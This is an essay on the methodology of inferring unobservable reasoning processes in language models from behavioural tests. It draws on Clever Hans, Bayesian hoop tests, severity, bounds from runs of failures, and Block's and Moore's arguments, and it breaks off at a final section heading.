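# Behavioural tests as necessary-condition evidence for unobservable epistemic processes in artificial systems

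## What does it mean to test for a process nobody can observe?

Epistemic processes, such as inferring, weighing evidence and revising a belief, are activities by which a person, an animal or a machine reaches or changes a conclusion. Nobody can watch such a process in another mind, and people disagree about whether artificial systems have them at all. Researchers therefore test for them indirectly. They work out what a system would have to do if the process were at work, set up conditions in which it would have to do it, and check whether it does. Missing behaviour counts against the claim that the process is at work, while the expected behaviour leaves the claim standing but may have another cause.

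### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten was showing a horse, Hans, to visitors in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also seemed to read, tell the time and know which day of the week a date fell on. Von Osten had taught him for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame, as one would teach a schoolchild. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the usual animal-training tricks, watched von Osten closely and agreed that they could find no signal. One of them, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then began a longer investigation, in which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

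Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, the English translation of his report, describes some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present knew it. In the latter, Pfungst held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum.

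| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In Pfungst's sample series for the numerals, Hans saw 8, 4, 7, 10 and 3 and tapped 14, 8, 9, 17 and 9. A horse that miscounts should sometimes tap too few times, but in this series Hans always tapped too many, as he would if he were waiting for a signal to stop.

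Pfungst puts the success rate without knowledge at 10 per cent at most, but Hans did better than that in two tests, getting 2 of 10 right in a test of memory and 4 of 14 in a test of the calendar. The calendar result can be explained by the stable keeper, who was standing by and happened to know the days for those four dates. Pfungst writes that "both man and beast were hopelessly lost" with more remote dates.

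Von Osten's side explained failures of this sort by saying that the horse noticed the questioner's ignorance, lost respect for him and played pranks. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, which rules out the suggestion that Hans failed because he was tired or out of sorts. It does not rule out pranks, because the supposed disrespect would come and go with the questioner's ignorance. Two further experiments do, because the questioner knew the answers in both. When large blinders kept the questioner out of the horse's sight, Hans got 2 of 35 right. When Hans wore the blinders but could see the questioner, he got 89 per cent of 56 right.

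Pfungst then found that Hans was watching the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and the horse began to tap. At the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and the horse stopped. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results.

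What this rules out is that the answers in the courtyard came from calculation. A horse that had worked out 3 plus 4 would not need a man's head to tell it when to stop. Whether Hans could have calculated at all is a different matter, and here Pfungst's flat statement that Hans can neither read nor count goes a shade further than his trials do. Years of carrots had taught the horse to tap until the head moved, and a horse with that habit might tap straight past 7 whatever it knew about numbers. (Psychologists separate competence, what a subject is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion.)

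Pfungst is more careful about animals in general. He concludes that nobody had proved that they think in concepts, and that nobody had yet suggested a suitable method of finding out. Stumpf went further, taking the failure of von Osten's immensely patient teaching to reveal any trace of conceptual thought as support for the old doctrine that animals, at least up to the hoofed ones, have none. This inference assumes that the teaching would have brought out the ability if Hans had it, which is doubtful because Hans could get just as many carrots by watching his teacher's head as by doing arithmetic.

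### Signature, assumption and shortcut

If Hans calculated, he had to be right at least fairly often when nobody around him knew the answer. That is the minimal signature of calculation, meaning the least behaviour a system must show if the process is at work under the conditions of the test. A necessary-condition test checks whether a process's minimal signature is present.

Every visitor could also see where Hans was looking, which was even plainer evidence. A horse has to look at a card to read it, but Pfungst noted that, so far as he could tell, Hans never looked at the words he was supposed to read or the objects he was supposed to count.

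A condition is necessary for a process if the process cannot be at work without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees that the process is at work. A necessary condition need not be sufficient, but Pfungst treated his test as if it were both. He wrote that a correct answer under his experimental conditions could be "the result of a rational process only", so a pass would have settled the inquiry in von Osten's favour. His own book gives grounds for an objection. The keeper's presence produced correct answers to questions that the questioner could not answer, and the reason was noticed only by luck. Even if nobody present could have given the answer away, a pass would not have proved that Hans was reasoning. Two monographs of the time credited him with a prodigious memory and nothing more, and Stumpf worked out that only forty-five ordered pairs of numbers have a sum of 10 or less,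 few enough for a patient trainer to drill one at a time. A horse trained that way would pass the whispering test on small sums without adding. It would be a small version of the lookup table that philosophers imagine, which stores an answer to every possible question.

The head movement, the keeper and the drilled sums are all shortcuts to the right answer that bypass the process being tested for. The signature rules out only the shortcuts that the test conditions block.

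A failed test is also hard to interpret, because even a horse that calculates will give no correct answer if it cannot hear the question, does not want the carrot or has hurt its foot. The test therefore relies on auxiliary assumptions, which are conditions besides the process that must hold for the signature to appear. The signature is necessary for the process only given these assumptions, so a failure counts against the process and the assumptions together. The tale of the disrespectful horse was a claim that one of the assumptions had failed. Anyone can make such a claim after any failure, so the experimenter has to check the assumptions separately. Pfungst's trials with a knowing questioner checked some of these assumptions by showing that the horse was willing to tap and able to stop at the right number a moment before or after it failed.

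Much later, animal psychologists turned these precautions into design rules, which *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) sets out for AI researchers. The task should presuppose only basic functions that the animal is known to have, such as moving about and wanting food. It should be impossible to solve without the skill under study. The experimenter should also remove or control for anything else that could lead to success, such as smells in a maze. In this report's terms, the experimenter secures the auxiliary assumptions, makes success a signature of the skill, and closes the shortcuts.

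### Right answers, capability and process

The artificial systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting and adding a small piece of text. Chatbots are language models with further training. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Many models also write out working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may or may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

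Discussions of such systems often conflate three claims that are easy to separate in the case of Hans. The first is that he gave right answers in the courtyard, which is true. The second is that he had a general capability for arithmetic, meaning that he would also get other sums right when other people asked them in other circumstances. The third is that he calculated, which is a claim about a process. The whispering test showed that right answers do not establish the capability. The capability would not establish the process either, since a pocket calculator and a good pupil both multiply reliably but in different ways. The process can also occur without right answers, as when a child adds on her fingers but loses count.

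A benchmark score shows that a model answered particular items correctly on one occasion. Whether it supports a broader claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property it is said to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her write-up of a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025. Her group gave puzzles to people and to three models, including OpenAI's o3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scoring usually covers only the grid, but Mitchell's group also asked for the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about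 70 per cent for the models. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that did not fit the examples, or one that fitted them but missed the concept the puzzle was about.

So a count of correct grids would have suggested that the models grasped the rules better than their own statements show. This is weaker evidence than Pfungst's fourteen taps, because a stated rule is itself output. People sometimes apply a rule that they word badly, which may account for some of their own missing 10 per cent, and a model could reach the grid by one route and then write down a rule that fits. A chain of thought is also behaviour, and although it is sometimes very informative, reading it is not the same as observing the process.

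### Reversing the evidence

Suppose a company claims its language model derives its answers from the evidence it receives. A tester gives the model a file about a box of vaccine and asks whether a clinic may use it. According to the file, the thermometer in the box never went above 5 degrees, the driver has an excellent record, and the vaccine is safe to use unless it has been warmer than 8 degrees. The model answers yes. The tester then changes only the thermometer reading, to a high of 15 degrees. If the model derives its answer from the evidence in the file, it must now answer no, and this change of answer is the minimal signature of that process.

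The second file is a counterfactual version of the first, a copy changed in one known respect so that the tester knows how the answer should change. If the model still answers yes, it did not derive that answer from the decisive line, provided that the auxiliary assumptions hold. For instance, the altered line must have reached the model, and the model must have understood the question and had room to reply. The model may have relied on the driver's record instead, or it may have answered yes because that is the usual answer to questions phrased like this one.

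If the model switches to no, the claim has met the condition but remains unverified, because a model that answered no whenever a file contained a two-digit temperature would also have switched. An answer that follows the evidence must also stay the same when the evidence hasn't changed. A model that changed its verdict because the tester changed the driver's name would lack evidence grounding, even if it had responded correctly to the thermometer reading.

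Pfungst's trial with 3 and 4 is the closest parallel to this in the story of Hans, though its design is reversed. He kept the problem fixed and changed the suspected cue, and the answer changed with the cue. In the vaccine file, the tester changes the evidence and holds the other possible cues as constant as she can. Both designs separate two things that normally occur together, so both can reveal what months of watching correct performances could not.

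### Why the study of animals met the problem first

A psychologist can ask a person how she reached an answer and use her account as evidence, however unreliable, but can only observe a horse's behaviour. Pfungst opens his book with this difficulty, explaining that the animal psychologist has to work from what the animal does, using concepts borrowed from human psychology. Comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and mind across species, had to build its methods within that limit.

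Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) point out in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that borrowed concepts can mislead in either direction. They use Hans as an example of crediting an animal with too much, and dogs as an example of crediting one with too little. In early studies, the experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and studies with other measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. The first experimenters had, in effect, relied on a false auxiliary assumption about what a dog attends to.

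Beyret and colleagues built a simulated arena with ramps, walls and food, where programs that learn to move around take 300 tests modelled on animal experiments. Voudouris and colleagues, among others, later advised testing language models with the same discipline. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) draws five principles for testing these models from research on animals. Mitchell considers designing controls for alternative strategies perhaps the most important principle of all, and finds that evaluators of AI largely ignore it. *CheeseBench* (2026) turns published laboratory protocols for rodents into tasks for language models, which receive no task-specific instructions and have only a numerical reward to learn from.

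Unlike an animal, however, a language model can explain itself fluently. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that a model's instructions, tools and safety training may substantially alter the psychological profile it appears to have, so a result from one set-up may not hold for the same model in another. The model may also have seen the test before, since Mitchell reports that benchmark questions appear in training data fairly often. A model that has seen the questions with their answers has a shortcut that Pfungst did not have to rule out when he tested Clever Hans with cards and whispered numbers.

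## Why does a failure tell more than a pass, and by how much?

In the vaccine test, let P be the claim that the model derives its answer from the evidence in the file, A the auxiliary assumptions, and S the minimal signature, which is the switch from yes to no. The test assumes that P and A together imply S. If the model still answers yes, S is false, so P and A cannot both be true. This inference is valid and is called modus tollens. If the model switches to no, nothing follows about P, because the model might also switch when P or A is false. Inferring P from S would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

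Karl Popper built his account of science on modus tollens. *Karl Popper on logic of falsification* (Matt, 2010) reproduces the passage where he writes it as ((t → p) · ~p) → ~t, where t is a system of statements and p is a conclusion that follows from t. The system includes both the theory and the initial conditions of the experiment. Popper says explicitly that a false p refutes the whole system without showing which statement is wrong, so the tester has to check the auxiliary assumptions separately.

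The deduction also needs a claim about specific conditions. If the company weakens its claim to say that its model derives answers from evidence under at least one prompt, a failure under a particular prompt does not contradict it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the similar example of "unicorns exist", which nobody can refute by failing to see a unicorn in a particular place.

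Popper ranked passes by how hard the test had been, but he denied that any number of them gives grounds for thinking a theory true, or even probably true. Most testers want to know how far a given result should change an undecided person's opinion.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists faced this problem when explaining single events, such as a war that did not break out, where they had only scattered evidence and could not run an experiment. Their method, process tracing, sorts evidence by how it bears on a hypothesis. Stephen Van Evera proposed four kinds of test in 1997, and Andrew Bennett later classified them by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting the hypothesis. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone or something has shattered the skull of a racehorse trainer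 named Straker.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to stay under consideration. Simpson remains a suspect because he carried a possible murder weapon, but many innocent men also carry heavy sticks. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing one does it little harm. The maid brought the stable boy drugged mutton from Straker's household, which shows that the plot began there, but a plot could have begun there without leaving such a trace. A straw-in-the-wind test slightly raises or lowers confidence in a hypothesis. For example, the bill for an expensive dress in Straker's pocket is weak evidence that he needed money. A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest. Single tests that do this are rare, and Holmes has to combine several weaker ones before he concludes that the horse kicked Straker.

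A necessary-condition test is a hoop test, but Collier points out that whether a test counts as one depends on what the investigator assumes. The suspect Simpson, for example, is a timid man. If a timid man could never have struck such a blow, Simpson has failed a hoop test and is innocent. If it is merely unlikely, his timidity is a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect. Similarly, anyone who calls a behaviour the minimal signature of reasoning assumes that a system without it cannot be reasoning, when they may only be justified in assuming that this is unlikely.

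In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) withdraws his earlier statement that a viable explanation must pass a hoop test. He now considers it misleading because some evidence is always unavailable, measurements can be inaccurate, and a test may fail because an auxiliary hypothesis is wrong. He recommends replacing the categories with two probabilities that can take any value between 0 and 1.

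### The calculation

These probabilities are the true-pass rate t, the probability that a system with the process passes, and the false-pass rate f, the probability that a system without it passes. A third number, the prior p, is the probability that the system has the process, as judged before the test. Bayes' rule then gives the probability after each result:

- after a pass: pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)
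- after a failure: p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the prior is 0.5, the true-pass rate is 0.95 and the false-pass rate is 0.60. Out of 200 systems, 100 have the process, and 95 of those pass while 5 fail. Of the 100 without it, 60 pass and 40 fail. Of the 155 systems that pass, 95 have the process, so a pass raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.61. Of the 45 that fail, only 5 have the process, so a failure lowers the probability to about 0.11.

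If the test becomes harder to pass without the process, so that the false-pass rate drops to 0.05, a pass raises the probability to 0.95 and a failure lowers it to 0.05. The asymmetry disappears, although the signature is as close to necessary as before.

The four kinds of test differ in just this way. In the table the prior is 0.5 throughout, and the rates are illustrative.

| Test | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
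|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With a smoking-gun test, a pass is more informative than a failure. In Bennett's example, which has a prior of 0.40, a true-pass rate of 0.20 and a false-pass rate of 0.05, a pass raises the probability to 0.73 and a failure lowers it only to 0.36. He also notes that a hoop test for a hypothesis is a smoking-gun test for its denial. The table shows this too, since a system that fails the hoop test has a 0.89 probability of lacking the process, and a system that passes the smoking-gun test has the same probability of having it.

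Provided that t is larger than f, a failure shifts the odds that the process is present by a larger factor than a pass does exactly when t and f add up to more than 1. A pass multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 1.58 for the hoop test, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which is one-eighth. In the limiting case, modus tollens, the signature is strictly necessary and the auxiliary assumptions are certain, so t is 1. The sum then exceeds 1 for any test that a system can pass without the process, and a failure takes the probability to zero. If the assumptions are uncertain and t is only 0.70, a failure on the same hoop test leaves the probability at 0.43.

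A failure changes the tester's confidence more than a pass does, but it happens less often. With the hoop test and an even prior, she should expect a pass 77.5 per cent of the time. The frequent small rises in probability balance the rare large drops, so on average she should expect to be as confident after the test as she was before it.

The prior matters too. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of the online textbook *Integrated Inferences*, gives the standard warning. A disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. Among 10,000 people, 99 of the 100 sick test positive, but so do 99 of the 9,900 healthy, so a person who tests positive has only a 50 per cent chance of being sick. Likewise, someone who puts the probability that a model weighs evidence at 0.1 moves to 0.15 after it passes the hoop test, and someone who starts at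 0.9 is still at 0.53 after it fails. Two people can therefore agree about both rates, watch the same failure and still disagree without either having made a mistake.

Finding a source for the rates is a harder problem. Bennett notes that in medicine they ideally come from many earlier cases, while social scientists often have to start with subjective guesses. The problem is if anything worse for language models, because estimating t properly would require a set of systems known to reason, and whether any exist is the question in dispute. Some methodologists whom Bennett cites think that numbers in such a setting convey false precision. He answers that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence already relies on these probabilities, and that writing them down lets other people object to them.

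Writing the probabilities down also lets us check whether they are consistent. Bennett calculates that a scholar whose confidence in a theory rises from 40 to 95 per cent on one piece of evidence must think the evidence just over 28 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Similarly, someone whose confidence that a model has the process rises from 50 to 95 per cent because it passed one test must think the test's false-pass rate is about 5 per cent or less. We can reasonably ask her why so few systems without the process would pass.

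### Several tests at once

A tester who wants a probability higher than 0.61 can give the model more tests. Suppose she has five independent tests, each with the same rates as the hoop test. Independence here means that, given whether a system has the process, its result on one test does not change its chances on another. The probability of passing all five is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for a system with the process and 0.60⁵, or about 0.08, for one without it. Passing all five therefore raises an even prior to 0.91.

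Each test wrongly fails 5 per cent of the systems that have the process, but the battery wrongly fails 23 per cent. The battery's pass rates for systems with and without the process add up to 0.85, so a pass is now stronger evidence than a failure. Failing the battery lowers the probability only to 0.20, whereas failing a single test lowered it to 0.11. Treating every test as strictly necessary would hide this, because a single failure would then refute the claim. On these rates, four passes and one failure leave the probability at 0.44, slightly below its starting value, while three passes and two failures lower it to 0.06.

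She could instead allow one slip. This nearly does away with false failures but lets more systems through without the process.

| Rule for passing | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| All of five, independent | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| At least four of five, independent | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
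| All of five, with a shared shortcut | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

In the last row, one shortcut works on every test. Half of the systems without the process have seen the source of all five tests and always pass. The other half pass each test with probability 0.2. The false-pass rate on any one test is still 0.60, so a tester who looked at the tests one at a time would notice nothing wrong. But half of the systems without the process now pass the whole battery. Passing all five tests therefore raises the probability only to 0.61, the same as passing a single test, and the battery produces many more false failures.

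Bennett makes the same point to historians. If one piece of evidence fully determines another, the second adds nothing, and weak tests add up to a strong case only if they are independent. He also calls for diverse evidence, because evidence that keeps bearing on the same rival explanation adds less each time. Five vaccine files that differ only in the driver's name and the town would each help rule out a model that relies on the driver's record, but none would expose a model that answers no to any two-digit temperature. A file in which the vaccine is safe up to 20 degrees and the thermometer shows 15 would expose that second model, so it would be more informative than all five.

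### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo also starts from the chance that a false hypothesis passes, but she does not convert it into a probability that the hypothesis is true. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) gives two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and there must be a high probability that the hypothesis "would not have passed the test so well" if it were false. For a pass-or-fail test, this probability is 1 minus the false-pass rate. It is 0.40 for the single hoop test, 0.92 for the battery of five independent tests and 0.50 for the battery with the shared shortcut.

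By Mayo's standard, a pass on the hoop test is hardly evidence, since most systems without the process would have passed too. Under Bayes' rule, it still raises the probability that the system has the process from 0.5 to 0.61. The two results differ partly because Mayo's standard assesses how well a test has probed a claim, rather than how probable the claim is. Her standard also needs no prior, which is an advantage with language models, where one reader may start at 0.9 and another at 0.01.

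The requirement also applies to failures, because the claim under test can be that the process is absent. A failure warrants that claim only if a system with the process would probably have passed, so the test's severity for this claim is its true-pass rate. A briefing on process tracing by TASO, a British research centre for higher education, illustrates the point with an example from Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has good evidence that the pocket has none, because they would almost certainly have felt a coin if one were there.

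Severity also depends on how the tester arrived at the result. A tester might try twenty differently worded prompts, each with a false-pass rate of 0.05, and report only the one on which the model passed. If the prompts are independent, a system without the process will pass on at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Severity therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.36, although the successful transcript looks the same. As a related precaution, the software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pairwise comparison between models, including those that a user might be tempted to leave out.

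Mayo's main target is a Bayesian method that compares two hypotheses by their Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a pass this is t/f. She quotes three defenders of the method, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, as accepting that once the data are in, their verdict is the same however severe or lax the testing was. Her objection is weaker than one might expect in the case of the twenty prompts. A Bayesian who takes the evidence to be "at least one of twenty prompts gave a pass" will use a false-pass rate of 0.64 and get a probability of about 0.61, which is suitably modest. The Bayesian goes wrong only if the tester doesn't report the other nineteen prompts. Mayo's objection is stronger where the researcher forms the hypothesis, or decides when to stop collecting data, after looking at the results.

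Her other complaint, which is more serious for tests of reasoning, is that comparing two hypotheses can make one look very good when both are poor. In an example she takes from the same three authors, one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, and so gives unlimited comparative support to the claim that 90 per cent are white. But nobody has tested the 90 per cent figure. If 30 per cent of the observed swans were white, 90 per cent would still fit the data better than zero.

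Evaluators of language models can underestimate the false-pass rate when they compare a score only with random guessing. A guesser would answer ten four-option questions correctly about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score makes guessing an unlikely explanation, but a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well. The false-pass rate is an average over every way of lacking the process, weighted by probability. If one in ten of the systems without the process has memorised the answers, the rate is at least 0.10, however unlikely a lucky run may be. *Bayesian Answers* points out that a jury need not list everyone else who might have committed a murder, since "guilty" and "not guilty" cover all the possibilities. This is logically correct, but jurors still need some idea of how the fingerprints could have got on the door if the accused is innocent. Similarly, testers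 need some idea of the shortcuts that would let a system pass without the process.

### How many failures make an absence?

A tester usually runs many trials and counts the passes and failures. Suppose a model fails all 20 trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.139. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 14 per cent. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 trials about 12 per cent of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the upper bound is about 1 per cent.

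Surgeons use a shortcut for this calculation because they too tend to take a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends dividing 3 by the number of cases to get an upper bound on the rate, provided there are more than 30 cases. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010), written for a general audience, applies the rule to proofreading. After twenty pages without a misprint, the upper bound on the share of pages with one is 15 per cent, and after 200 such pages it is 1.5 per cent. The bound keeps shrinking as the number of pages grows, but never reaches zero.

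In Pfungst's tests, Hans the horse found none of 12 written words when nobody knew the answer, which by itself is compatible with a success rate of up to 22 per cent. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans found 14 of 14, which is hardly compatible with a rate below 81 per cent. The gap between the two conditions is much stronger evidence against Hans's ability to read than the zero alone.

Reports on language models often say that a model "cannot" do something, which can mean several things. Strictly, "absent" means that the success rate is zero, or no better than guessing where guessing can succeed, and no finite run of failures can prove this. "Below a stated threshold" means that the upper bound on the success rate is under a rate the tester fixed beforehand. Trials can support this claim, and the number needed depends on the threshold. Five failures in a row are enough to exclude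 a success rate of 50 per cent, but it takes 59 to exclude 5 per cent and 299 to exclude 1 per cent. A handful of trials is therefore enough if a system with the process should succeed at least half the time.

"Unreliable" means that the system succeeds on some trials and fails on others. A model that solves 12 of 20 open-ended problems has a success rate between about 39 and 81 per cent, and it would be false to call the behaviour absent. On 20 yes-or-no questions, however, random guessing gets 12 or more right about a quarter of the time, so the same count would not show that the behaviour was present.

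A Bayesian can instead start with a prior distribution over the success rate and update it after a run of failures. The result depends on the prior, even when the tester tries to choose a neutral one. One common prior treats every success rate as equally likely, and after 20 failures it gives a 4.5 per cent chance of success on the next trial. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives 2.4 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and advises researchers to use what they know about the subject. It also warns against using the 95 per cent bound as a cautious estimate, because exaggerating the success rate may harm later calculations and decisions.

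### Repeated runs and related items

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent, and with language models they often are not. A model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that running each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty in an average score. It reduces the uncertainty from the model's varying answers to a given question, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

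Claims of absence can depend heavily on whether repeated runs are independent. Suppose the 300 failures came from 15 runs on each of 20 files. If the runs are independent, the tester has 300 observations and an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate. If the model always does the same thing with the same file, she has only 20 observations and a bound of 14 per cent. The usual error-bar formula does not show this difference. For answers marked right or wrong, the error bar is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the average score and n the number of questions. With no successes, s is zero, so the error bar is zero whatever the value of n. The formula does not work in this case, so a zero error bar does not mean the result is certain.

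Related items cause the same problem. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this with a real model, the standard error (the typical size of the error in an average score) rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if DROP had only about a thousand independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled for a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth for another reading test, RACE-H. The correction varies so much that the tester has to calculate it for each test.

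There are several ways to adjust standard errors for similarity within groups of items. Miller adds up how far the scores within each group move together. *evalci* repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the data and measures how much the average varies. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that handles any number of systems at once, but assumes that items are equally alike in every group. Miller's sum is safer when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others do not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing from the same year that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported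 ones.

Related items can also help if the tester wants to measure a difference rather than an average. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. Both tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference without adding questions. The same method works for one model on two versions of an item. Some vaccine files are harder to follow than others whatever the thermometer shows, so a tester who compares each file with its own counterfactual version needs fewer files to detect a given effect than one who compares the averages of two separate sets.

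## Why does passing not show that the process is there?

Estimating a false-pass rate requires thinking of systems that would pass the test without the process. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described one that would pass any conversation test with a time limit.

### A table of every conversation

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, starts from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so Block first improves the test by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those no judge happens to make.

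Block's machine has this capacity. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists the strings in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it picks one of the strings that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

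Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. He compares it to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but nobody who knows his method would take them as evidence of his talent.

Block concludes that no behavioural capacity is sufficient for intelligence, which also depends on how the behaviour is produced. He rules out only some ways of producing it. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds turned out to work quite differently from ours. He admits that he cannot say exactly what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information.

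Measuring more of the behaviour does not expose a table-lookup program, because its programmers can add whatever the tester measures to the table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that a judge could time the replies, since a person should need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The programmers would therefore have to store a time for every character, which they can do. They could also store hesitations and typing errors.

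McDermott nevertheless rejects the comparison with a toaster. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them, a step they can automate. If someone had a computer model of a human mind, the table might be a sped-up version of that model, with no team of authors behind it. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the model. This makes it less obvious that the machine is mindless, but it doesn't help the tester. If a table derived from such a model had the same entries as one written by hand, no conversation could show her which one she was talking to.

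Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. If he is right, a good enough behavioural test would detect that lack, so behaviour could in principle still serve as a criterion. The tester would, however, need to find a question that reveals it.

### No experiment is long enough

Block's machine replies sensibly to everything for an hour. A real tester does not know even that much about a system, because she sees only its replies to the questions she asked. The mathematician Edward Moore showed in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that asking more questions cannot remove this limitation.

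A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input, which together with its current state determines its next state. Its output depends on the state it is in. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same result but that some further experiment could distinguish from the first.

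The proof constructs such a machine. Suppose an experiment on machine S consists of 1,000 inputs. Machine T is a copy of S with a counter attached. For the first 1,000 inputs T does exactly what S would do, and after that it gives different outputs. T needs roughly a thousand times as many states as S, but still finitely many. The experiment cannot distinguish T from S, although one more input would. Extending the experiment to 1,001 inputs exposes T, but not a similar machine whose counter runs one step further. Starting again with fresh copies of the machine does not help either, because the counter only has to last as long as the longest run.

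Trial software that stops working after thirty days is a machine of this kind. A language model can cause the same problem without containing a counter. It might handle every vaccine file of up to ten pages correctly but make mistakes on longer ones, and a tester who used only short files would not find out.

Moore and Block identify problems with different inferences. Moore's theorem concerns the inference from the answers a tester has seen to a general capability, since machine T eventually behaves differently from S. Block grants that his machine has the capability but denies that this implies the process. A tester who wants to infer a process from a pass has to justify both inferences.

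Moore's theorem depends on letting T have more states than S. If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and knows that the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify it, apart from differences that never affect its behaviour. This is impractical for computers, because a device with only 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10^301 states, and the experimenter would have to take it through all of them. In practice she has to judge, on grounds other than the test, that machines like T are improbable. This judgement enters the calculation through the prior and the false-pass rate.

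### The summation room

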